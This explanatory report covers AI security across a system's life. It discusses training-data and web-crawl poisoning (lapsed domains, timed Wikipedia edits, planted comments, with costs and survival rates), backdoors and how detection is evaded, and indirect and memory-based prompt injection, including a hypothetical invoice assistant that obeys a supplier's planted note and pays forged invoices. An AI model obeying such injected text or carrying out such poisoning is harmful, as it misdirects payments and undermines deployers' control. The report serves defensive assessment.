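# Security risk across the life of an AI system: data, training, context, tools and memory

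## Why an AI system's security does not end at its release

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attempts to make an AI system act against its operators' wishes or to extract what it holds. Most of the systems it now deals with are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Ordinary software around the model fetches documents, carries out actions the model requests and keeps notes between uses. Outsiders write much of what goes into such a system, including the web pages developers train the model on and the emails and files it processes once in use. An *influence path* is any route by which content that someone supplies at one time can change what the system does later.

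### The life of one system

The life of a hypothetical assistant that processes incoming invoices for a mid-sized company begins with data collection. The *provider*, the party that develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others, gathers text from web crawls, licensed collections and usage records from earlier systems. In pretraining, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts the next token of that text well. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller set of examples, in this case perhaps invoices paired with the correct bookkeeping entries.

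Both datasets are vulnerable to *poisoning*, in which someone plants content in training data, a retrieval store or memory so that the system later behaves as they want. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the footer of an invoice.

The provider tests and approves a fixed version of the assistant, then puts it into use as a *release*. The company that buys it is the *deployer*, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority. The model's weights do not change after release, but the model has not yet received most of the information it will work from. At each step, the surrounding software assembles a *context*, all the text the model gets for that step, including its instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, memories and tool results. The retrieved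 documents come from a retrieval store, an index of company files that the software searches for relevant passages.

A *tool* is an outside function or service that the model can call, such as one that sends mail or runs code. The invoice assistant has one tool that looks up a supplier's bank details in a register and another that schedules payments. The model chooses between them using only a short description of each, written by whoever maintains that tool. *Persistent memory* is information that the system saves from one session and reads in later ones.

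The sequence is also a loop, because developers feed logs and user feedback from deployed systems back into training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes this loop and maps the stages in detail. A sentence in an invoice that a deployed system reads could therefore affect the weights of a later model.

Content is stored for later use at several stages of an AI system's life. It enters the store at a *write point*, and the system later uses it at a *read point*. The two may be a year or more apart in training, but only an afternoon apart in memory. Researchers divide the life cycle in different ways. *AgentWard* (2026) uses five stages for an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools), and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) uses six phases for memory alone.

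### What a release assessment covers

A conventional security assessment applies to one version of a product. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which governments recognise one another's security certificates for IT products, a certificate covers the version that the evaluators examined. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* says that when a product goes from v1.0 to v1.0.1, the certificate no longer applies. Under Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004), a new release, a patched copy and the same version on a different hardware platform all count as changed products. The developer analyses the impact of the change. If the certifying authority agrees that the impact is minor, the certificate extends to the changed product; if it is major, an independent evaluator has to re-examine the product.

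Such an assessment works inside a *deployment boundary*, the line around one released system in one setting. This boundary made sense for software with fixed code, because evaluators could read the code and the data passing through a well-built program did not rewrite it. When someone changed the code, the version number changed too, so people knew to check again. Even then, the arrangement had gaps. According to the 2004 document, the lighter procedure for minor changes gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate.

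Changes to non-executable text in source code, such as programmers' comments, are typically minor, but a system built on a language model has no text that is comparably safe to change. A tool's description, a paragraph in an indexed file and a saved note are all non-executable, yet any of them can alter what the system does, such as the next payment it makes.

Methods for assessing AI systems have changed little. Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors mostly test either the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box, while the provider, application developer and user each see only the components they manage. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a system can be safe in static tests but unsafe over time. Experiments in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) support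 this warning. In its benchmark, systems that resisted direct attacks and completed their normal tasks could still be substantially vulnerable when a later request reused stored material.

### Weights do not read like code

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the components of an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts include scripts, prompt templates and configuration files. A reviewer can compare two versions line by line and spot, for example, a new line that sends passwords to an attacker's server. Model weights are trained artifacts, and two versions may differ slightly in millions of numbers. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers how the model will respond to a given input.

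Testing can miss a backdoor because the planted behaviour appears only when a tester happens to type the trigger, which the attacker has kept secret (Bulut, 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*).

The claim that weights are unreadable now needs some qualification. Bulut wrote a script that summarizes the differences between a trusted base model and a fine-tuned version on one page, and had a language model review the page. This check flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a small model (270 million weights) and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the fine-tuning came as an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, it flagged none of 48 backdoored cases. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered pieces of the trigger phrase itself from small models, then showed that an attacker who knows the method can evade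 it without weakening the backdoor.

Both methods need a trusted earlier version for comparison, which does not exist if the pretraining data was already poisoned. Detection also has a narrow theoretical limit. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for one simple class of models and under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can detect a certain backdoor, even with access to every weight.

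A general method for reading large models is not close either. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models' internal mechanisms in full, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. A deployer cannot yet settle whether to trust a large model by inspecting its weights.

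### Instructions and data arrive as one stream

The second difference from ordinary software is how a model takes its input. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL is the language in which programs query databases. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them as commands. The fix was the parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run it as one. This works because a database handles commands and data differently.

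A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the deployer's instructions, a clerk's request and a supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, and it only predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore the system's previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content that the system reads while doing a task, as if they were legitimate.

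Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritise real instructions and by marking outside text as data. David C judges that neither measure is likely to eliminate the vulnerability as parameterised queries did for SQL injection, so designers should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

### An email that outlasts its reading

In March, a supplier sends the invoice assistant an invoice with a covering email. The email says that the company's supplier register is out of date and asks for payment to the bank details on the invoice. The assistant processes the invoice and, using its feature for remembering preferences, saves a note that the register is out of date and that it should use the bank details on the invoice. The clerk closes the session, and some weeks later somebody deletes the email.

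In every later session, the software loads the saved preferences into the context before the new invoice. The assistant now pays whatever account an invoice names, for every supplier, so in June it pays a forged invoice in another supplier's name. The sentence was written to memory once, from an email in March, but is read again with each invoice. Nothing the provider tested has changed. The weights and version number are the same, and the software would pass a check against its signed release. But the sentence, which began as an outsider's claim, is now stored among the company's own preferences with no mention of its origin.

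In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), text on a web page leads an agent to record that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification, and the agent skips it in every later session. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such notes did not measurably fade on their own over five later rounds.

Legitimate businesses already try a milder version. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each prompt was meant to make the reader's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. How well the prompts worked varied by assistant and over time.

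The wording of a planted note strongly affects whether the attack works. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, of 73.6% for planted facts and 6.8% for planted preferences. These figures are averages over five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks, and such a rate means little unless the reader knows which attempts it counts. The invoice assistant files its note as a preference, but the harmful part is a statement of fact about the register.

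### Where influence sits and how it ends

Text that is only in the context is gone when the session closes. Anything that lasts longer must be stored elsewhere, and where it is stored largely determines what must be done to remove it.

| Where the influence sits | How it gets there | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Poisoned training or fine-tuning data | Retraining, or withdrawal of the release |
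| Retrieval store | A document that the software indexes | Deletion from the index |
| Tool definition | An edit by the tool's owner | Restoring the old definition, or removing the tool |
| Memory | A note that the system saves | Deletion, or expiry if the designers set a time limit |
| Effects in the world | An action through a tool | Reversal where possible, otherwise nothing |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks forms of memory by how long they last, and places fine-tuned weights among the most persistent and the hardest to update or audit. Saved memories are easier to clean, at least once somebody suspects a problem. Microsoft advises users to open the list of saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

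Influence also spreads from one row of the table to another. Deleting the March preference prevents the next wrong payment, but it does not recover the money sent in June. If the provider collects session logs for fine-tuning, examples of the assistant ignoring the register may already be in the next training set.

### The objection that none of this is new

A security engineer might call all of this ordinary software supply-chain security under a new name. Attackers have long slipped malicious code into libraries that other programs depend on. Stored content that does harm later is familiar too. Xie and colleagues liken their attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a script in, say, a website's comment section and later visitors' browsers run it.

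A good deal of evidence supports the objection. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to the "glue code" that joins components rather than to the model, and many of the weak points it lists are familiar ones, such as shared credentials and vulnerable dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, which stole cloud credentials and access keys. That attack would have worked on any popular library. The exposure is also large, since a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that the two researchers measured pulls in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

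Established security practices carry over to AI systems, and a deployer that neglects them should start there. Digital signatures let a deployer confirm that a file is the one the publisher released. Pinning each dependency to an exact version keeps another version from being swapped in unnoticed, and patching fixes known vulnerabilities in the surrounding software. Record-keeping carries over in part. *Provenance* is the record of where data, a model or a memory came from and what was done to it. An *attestation* is a signed statement, by a party or by hardware, about how something was made or what is running. An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up a system.

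Training is harder to verify than a reproducible software build. An outside party can rebuild a conventional program from source and, if the build is reproducible, get the same file bit for bit, so a mismatch exposes tampering. Two training runs with the same data and code produce different weights, because tiny variations in the order of arithmetic accumulate over millions of steps. If an attacker breaks into a provider's training cluster, the provider can therefore issue a poisoned model with a valid signature and attestation, and a mismatch on repeating the run would not show that anyone had tampered with it.

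Version control is also weaker for AI systems than for ordinary software. A package manager rejects a library that conflicts with another, but no standard mechanism checks that a retrieval index matches the model that produced it, so a mismatch makes the answers worse without raising an error. A provider that serves its model over the internet can also replace it without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

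Of the problems an AI system can have, stored text is the one that ordinary software patching fixes least well. A website prevents stored cross-site scripting by encoding each comment so that browsers display it and never run it, but no known encoding reliably stops a language model from acting on the supplier's sentence. If the company installs a new release of the invoice assistant but keeps its saved preferences, the new version will load the March note the first time it runs.

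## Listing every way outsiders can change later behaviour

Nobody at the invoice company looked for the March note because nobody had written down that a supplier's email could end up among the assistant's saved preferences. An inventory of influence paths records each way an outsider can change the assistant's later behaviour, with one row per path.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep a full inventory of their assets and the connections between them. This helps, but a complete list of assets can still miss a route by which outsiders can change later behaviour. The invoice company could have listed its mailbox, memory store and payment tool without anyone noticing that mail reaches memory and that memory affects payments.

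### What to record about each path

Working backwards is usually quickest, because a system tends to have fewer read points than write points. An engineer prints the whole context for one real task and marks where each passage came from, such as a retrieved document, a saved note or a tool's description. From each passage, the engineer traces the software back to the store, then to the write point, then to everyone who can add text there. The engineer also lists the tools the model could call after reading the passage. A printout from a different task often contains new passages, because retrieval depends on the request. The weights never appear in a printout, so they need their own rows.

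Each row has nine fields: who can write, the write point, the store, what transforms the content on the way, the read point, how long the content lasts, what it can cause, who can delete it, and who owns the path. Some are easy to fill in wrongly.

"Who can write" means the person with the least access who can get words into the store by any route. For example, a supplier wrote to the invoice assistant's memory even though no supplier has an account on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes four relevant capabilities an attacker may have: controlling some of the training data, sending queries to the model, modifying documents or web pages that the model will read in use, and changing the model's parameters. Checking each store against all four catches writers who are not on any access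 list.

The list should name each store of data separately, because the word "poisoning" does not identify which one was attacked, and cleaning one does not clean the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that people use the word for attacks on pretraining data, retrieval collections, tool descriptions, memory and even monitoring logs.

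Transformations such as summarising matter because they can destroy evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes summaries that lose the exact identifier or date a later action needs but still score well on tests of recall. A summary can also drop the sender's name.

The lifetime of content runs from when it is written to when it could last be read, including any time it lies unused. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts most attacks by whether they take effect within one model call, within a session, across sessions, or from a payload in the weights or training data. A lifetime in days is more useful to an assessor, because "across sessions" could mean two days or two years.

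The effect of a path depends partly on how the system treats the content it carries. Ding and colleagues ask whether each stored item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent will carry out. A sentence about new bank details can redirect every payment if the system treats it as a policy, but it does little harm as evidence for a clerk to check.

The owner has to notice that an item should be deleted, but often someone else has the ability to delete it. Deletion may also leave summaries and index entries behind. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that the research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing or undoing it. An assessor should therefore delete a test item and search for anything left behind before filling in this field.

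A row ends at the read point. If the read leads to a new write, as when the assistant reads an email and saves a note, the note gets its own row and the two rows refer to each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) divides an attack into six stages: insertion, the agent's encounter with the content, its interpretation, the resulting action, persistence or spread, and detection and recovery. An assessor can use these stages to check for missing rows. If they can name another store at the persistence stage, they need to add another row.

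### Five lifecycle models to start from

A printed context doesn't record what happened before the model arrived, so the assessor needs a list of earlier stages. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks mainly into those at training time and those at inference, when the trained model is in use. ETSI groups 13 principles under five phases. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four stages and lists security controls for each, ranked by how much risk they might remove. *AgentWard* covers the five stages of a running agent. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole life of a system into 32 stages. The March note is a fair test of all five schemes.

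| Model | Division | Where the March note falls | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Training time, inference time | Inference, as indirect prompt injection, with no place for its weeks in storage | Working out who can write |
| ETSI | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Asset inventory and monitoring | Finding who has a duty |
| RAND | Design, develop, deploy, operate | Input validation, in the operate stage | Choosing controls |
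| *AgentWard* | Initialization, input, memory, decision, execution | Enters at input, passes into memory, resurfaces at decision | Paths inside a running agent |
| Batzolis and colleagues | 32 stages in four layers | No stage of its own; orchestration and the vector store come nearest | Paths that begin before release |

The NIST taxonomy has only a short section on agents, which mentions memory in passing as a feature they may have. ETSI defines data poisoning as malicious data in training datasets, so an operator who follows that definition could report no poisoning while the March note was redirecting payments. RAND's guide applies 11 of its 15 families of controls in all four stages. It repeats them on purpose, because controlling access to a training cluster takes different work from controlling access to a live service. But the repetition means an assessor cannot use the stages to locate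 a path.

*AgentWard* covers the note best because it places a trust boundary between temporary and persistent state, which is where the supplier's claim became a company preference. However, its stages begin when the agent starts up, so it doesn't cover a poisoned training set. A deployer can use it for the running system and take the earlier stages from Batzolis and colleagues.

### What a finer division gains and costs

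The 32 stages fall into four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. Batzolis and colleagues put two activities in separate stages only if they differ in who has access, what that access exposes or how someone would reach it, and the difference is large enough to change the security concerns.

They apply the rule to supervised fine-tuning and alignment, which other frameworks often merge. In supervised fine-tuning, a dishonest data curator can plant bad pairs of instructions and answers. In alignment, as they use the word, people rank the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those rankings and guides further training. The people who rank the answers or train the second model could corrupt the rankings or that model. An assessor who treated the two as one might check every instruction pair and never look at the rankings.

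The same reasoning produces 13 stages that, according to Batzolis and colleagues, existing frameworks do not clearly separate. One is updates. A customer may carefully examine the first version of a model, but later versions arrive automatically, often without manual review. Another is optimization, because a model can behave well at full numerical precision but differently after someone compresses it to make it cheaper to run.

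Finer stages can also show where a defence failed. In 2024, attackers exploited the way model files load on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The 32-stage model has separate stages for packaging a model, signing it and listing it in a registry. A two-phase model puts all three in one category, so it doesn't show which safeguard failed. Batzolis and colleagues use the case only as an illustration. They derived the stages from existing literature and have not yet validated them with practitioners.

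The model would be hard to keep up to date. With 12 operational sub-stages and nine governance categories, it has 53 points at which to ask questions. Nine fields for each would make 477 entries, more than a mid-sized company will keep current. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge the burden and propose three tiers of adoption. An organisation can begin with the four layers and the three points at which responsibility passes from one party to the next. In the second tier it adds the 13 new stages to its existing framework, and in the third it adopts the full model. They warn that skipping a stage leaves the risk it addresses in place.

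The list of 32 stages omits agent memory, which seems to qualify as a separate stage under the rule. Outsiders write to memory through the model's save function, the store exposes the company's working preferences, and the route differs from the one into a document index. Batzolis and colleagues concede that the rule may produce too few stages where little research has been published, and they call it a guiding heuristic. The rule is more useful than the list because an assessor can start with the four layers and split a row whenever one of the three answers changes.

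### A worked register

The following system and its numbers are invented. A wholesaler rents a hosted model that a contractor has fine-tuned for accounts work. This accounts assistant reads supplier mail, retrieves policy documents, calls mail and payment tools, and keeps memory. It can schedule payments below €5,000 without a clerk's approval. The wholesaler draws up its register 150 days after release.

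| Rank and path | Who can write | Write point and store | What transforms it | Read point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | Anyone whose mail the assistant reads; clerks | Save function; memory store | The model's summary, which drops the sender | Start of every session |
| 2. Session logs | The same people | Nightly export; contractor's storage, then weights | Selection of sessions that clerks approved; training | Every call to the next version |
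| 3. Supplier mail | Anyone with the address | Accounts mailbox | Conversion of attachments to text | Sessions that open or search the thread |
| 4. Supplier remarks | Any registered supplier | Free-text box on a web portal; supplier register | Nothing | Payment tool's results for that supplier |
| 5. Payment tool's description | The tool's vendor | Vendor's server; tool registry | Nothing | Start of every session |
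| 6. Policy documents | 40 staff with editing rights | Shared folder; retrieval index | Overnight splitting into passages | Searches on policy |
| 7. Fine-tuning examples | Contractor's staff | Training upload; weights | Training | Every call |
| 8. Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes web pages | Provider's crawl; weights | Filtering; training | Every call |

The remaining fields follow, with a last column for what the wholesaler's test at release could have found.

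| Path | Lifetime in days | What it can cause | Who can delete it | Owner | Test at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | No limit (oldest note: 150) | Wrong account for every supplier | Any clerk, note by note | Nobody | Misses it |
| 2. Session logs | Up to 360 | A next version that skips checks | Contractor, easily only before training | Nobody | Misses it |
| 3. Supplier mail | 90 | One wrong payment | Mail administrator | Accounts manager | Covers it with sample attacks |
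| 4. Supplier remarks | 730 | Payment of that supplier's false invoices | Purchasing team | Disputed | Misses later edits |
| 5. Payment tool's description | No limit (last edit: 45 days ago) | Wrong details in any payment | Vendor; IT can disconnect the tool | IT | Misses later edits |
| 6. Policy documents | 365 | Payments without the usual checks | Any of the 40 editors | Finance director | Misses later edits |
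| 7. Fine-tuning examples | 200 | Wrong payments when a trigger appears | Contractor, by retraining | IT | Finds it only with the trigger |
| 8. Pretraining text | 700 | Wrong payments when a trigger appears | Provider, by retraining | Provider | Finds it only with the trigger |

Some lifetimes add the time before an input takes effect to the time it stays in effect. The contractor retrains every 180 days, so a session log may wait 180 days for the next training run and then affect the weights for another 180. The figure for pretraining text assumes 300 days between the provider's crawl and the model's release, then 400 days in service.

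Every path can end in a wrong payment that no clerk approved, so the paths are ranked by how little someone needs to aim content at this company, rather than by severity. An email is enough to reach memory, session logs and the mailbox. Using supplier remarks requires a registered account, and the next three paths require a position inside the vendor, the wholesaler or the contractor. Someone who plants pretraining text has to get it past the provider's filters and guess, perhaps a year ahead, which model the wholesaler will rent. Where two paths need the same access, the longer-lived one ranks higher.

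One wrong entry can change this order. If the contractor turned out to build its examples from unscreened supplier invoices, fine-tuning examples would move from seventh place to third, just behind the session logs.

The wholesaler tested its release with 200 sample emails, an empty memory, and that day's remarks, tool descriptions and policy documents. For five of the eight paths, the content that could do harm did not yet exist. Any backdoor from fine-tuning or pretraining was already in the weights, but the testers did not have its trigger. The test was fair only for supplier mail. A tester could cover memory better by sending a hostile email, closing the session and processing another supplier's invoice the next day.

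Few ready-made benchmarks test attacks that persist across sessions or in a model's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers work up to April 2026, reports that none of the benchmarks it examined test either kind. That claim is too strong for attacks in the weights, since the same survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight backdoor strategies. The benchmark in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* partly covers attacks that persist through stored content.

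### How inventories go wrong

People overlook loops from use back into training because they rarely think of an email as training data. The 32-stage model by Batzolis and colleagues splits the loop between feedback collection, data sourcing and an operational sub-stage for human feedback, so three teams could each do their part without anyone examining the whole. At the wholesaler, IT set up the nightly export to monitor quality, and the contractor found it a convenient source of examples. If the contractor also keeps those examples for the training run after next, the 360 days become 540. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback, which gives an assessor grounds to ask where the feedback came from.

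Data stores that no one is responsible for tend to be added as part of a convenient feature. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that two of them, Cline and Gemini CLI, let the model write its own lasting instructions. Gemini CLI appends them to a file called GEMINI.md. Other agents load instruction files that only users write, so someone listing configuration files could easily assume a programmer wrote GEMINI.md. Ding and colleagues also include lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, shared workspaces and the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted, which most people would not call memory. Asking each team what it stores will miss some of these, so it is safer to list every file, database and service that the agent's account can write to.

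The list can also miss whole systems. In *SoK*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff adopt without approval or documentation. If a clerk pastes supplier emails into a public chatbot and copies the answer into a policy document, this opens a path for outside influence that no access list will show.

Supplier remarks are an example of a path that gets missed because it crosses two teams. Purchasing runs the portal and treats the remarks box as a place for delivery notes. IT treats anything the payment tool returns as internal data. Each team's list is accurate, but neither includes the route by which text typed by a supplier reaches the model's context.

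Thapa and colleagues describe a larger hypothetical case, involving an assistant at an electricity grid operator. An adversary tampers with a source the assistant retrieves documents from, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. They note that a lifecycle taxonomy would split this one event across data integrity before deployment, integration during deployment and monitoring afterwards. A register should therefore use a single row to track the content through every stage it reaches, with the lifecycle stages recorded as labels on that row.

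Such a row still needs one owner. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a problem to the earliest stage at which someone materially introduced it or could still have constrained it. For supplier remarks, that was when IT connected the payment tool and let free text through with its results, so IT should own the path even though the text is stored in purchasing's database. The answer is less clear for memory, which the paper splits across three stages. It places the choice to have memory in deployment, misuse of memory during a task in operation, and faults that appear after an update in maintenance. The wholesaler would do best to give the whole row to whoever can switch memory off.

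A register also goes out of date. ETSI requires threats to be reviewed again whenever someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. For the wholesaler, that includes connecting another tool or extending how long the mailbox keeps messages.

A marked message will expose some forgotten paths. Vassilev and colleagues describe how privacy researchers plant canaries (artificial, easily recognised examples) in training data and then look for them in a model's output. The wholesaler could similarly send its own assistant an invoice with a made-up reference number and, a week later, search for that number in the memory, the retrieval index, the logs and the contractor's storage. If the number turns up in a place that has no row in the register, the register is missing a path. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because a summary may have dropped the number but kept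 an instruction that appeared beside it.

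## Checking who can write into the training data

The wholesaler's register has one row for pretraining text and lists its writers as anyone who publishes web pages. More detail would be of little use to a deployer. But the provider that collects the text and the contractor that fine-tunes the model need a row for each source, because sources differ in who can write to them and for how long.

| Source | Who can write | When | Would the collector notice? |
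|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone with a website, and anyone who can comment on someone else's | Until the crawler's next visit | Seldom, since filters mostly check form |
| Public code and encyclopedias | Anyone with an account | Until the collector copies the repository or article | Sometimes, if maintainers or editors react before the copy |
| Bought or downloaded datasets | The seller and its suppliers; for a list of web addresses, whoever owns each address today | Until the download, which may come years after the dataset's release | Only by comparing the files with a fingerprint or an older copy |
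| Paid annotators | The annotators, the authors of their instructions, intruders on the labelling platform | During labelling | Often for one careless annotator, seldom for bad instructions |
| Model-generated data | Anyone who influenced the generating model or the text it rewrites | Before and during generation | Seldom, since the result reads well and looks like the collector's own work |
| Records of use | Users, and everyone whose emails, pages or files the system reads | Every day after release | Seldom, since the records look like ordinary work |

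Data bought from a vendor can change without any attack. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the vendor may alter how it cleans the data without any change appearing in the buyer's own version history.

Data collectors can check annotators by giving two of them the same item. This catches a single dishonest annotator, but if someone has altered the instructions, every annotator makes the same mistake and agreement stays high. Collectors therefore have to keep old versions of the instructions as well as the labels.

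Model-generated data can hide where a claim came from. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages as cleaner text before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects planted text. Rewriting removed odd strings, such as those meant to make a model answer with nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. The surviving claims have new wording and appear to come from the developer.

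### Lapsed domains and timed edits

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it and what they would cost.

The first attack works on large image datasets that are only lists of web addresses and captions. Publishers release lists because storing the images is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each user then downloads the images from the listed addresses. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and choose what the old addresses return. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. A newer list, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting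 it, and some of the domains collected early on had already lapsed.

To see whether anyone still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found only a domain speculator serving adverts.

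The second attack uses Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers download because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when the copying program reaches it. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would copy an article, usually to within about half an hour, by adding the article's delay in the previous snapshot to the new snapshot's start time. Roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour, so a malicious edit made shortly before the predicted time could still be on the page when the program copied it.

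From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would have got into the English snapshot, though they made no edits themselves. The estimate leaves out bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower it, and repeated attempts on the same article, which would raise it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier targets than the English one, with an estimated share as high as 25.3%.

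Six of the image datasets now come with a hash for each image (a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes), and the most popular download program can check downloaded images against these hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release have no hashes.

### Getting into a stored crawl

Text models mostly avoid the problem of lapsed domains because their developers start from stored crawls. The largest public one is Common Crawl, a free archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month and supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Buying a domain after the page has been crawled does not change the stored copy. But if the page was already poisoned when it was crawled, a hash check won't detect the poisoning, because the hash will match the poisoned copy.

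Graf and colleagues asked how likely it is that a comment on somebody else's page ends up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers. Then they ran the programs that turn pages into plain text, where 71.9% survived, and the Dolma 3 filters, where 5.5% of those survived. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a randomly chosen page:

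0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Earlier experiments found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To poison that many, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, but most of those have no comment section and a program can skip them. By the same figures, about 6,300 pages with comment sections would be enough, if each site accepts the comment and the crawler returns to collect it.

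Those conditions matter because Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites and did not measure how many real sites would block a bot. They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. That comparison overstates the attack, since an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. Adverts were useless for this purpose because they load after the page, and Common Crawl saves the page before its scripts run.

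Opponents of AI have already put something similar on the web. Some run tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Others send crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that produces plausible text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training set. These are tiny amounts, and nobody has shown that they changed a model.

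The filter results are more worrying. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filtering pipeline for training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The code would have to be in a public repository to reach a training set this way, and a tool that uploads it automatically already exists. In one tarpit the researchers rebuilt, 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's filters when paragraphs ended in a full stop, compared with 16.4% when they did not.

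### The Pravda network in crawls and weights

The best-known suspected attempt to plant web content for AI models to pick up is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual European model, reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than at persuading individual people, though this motive is an inference.

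*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The sites contributed to the increase by publishing directories that help crawlers find their pages. 40,000 pages are only about 0.002% of the two billion in a single monthly crawl, but their share of the text on a narrow subject, such as an obscure claim about Ukraine, could be much larger.

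Whether models learned anything from those pages is unknown. DFRLab gave a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not cover them. It did cover older propaganda, with mixed results:

- The model completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
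- It reproduced nothing from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
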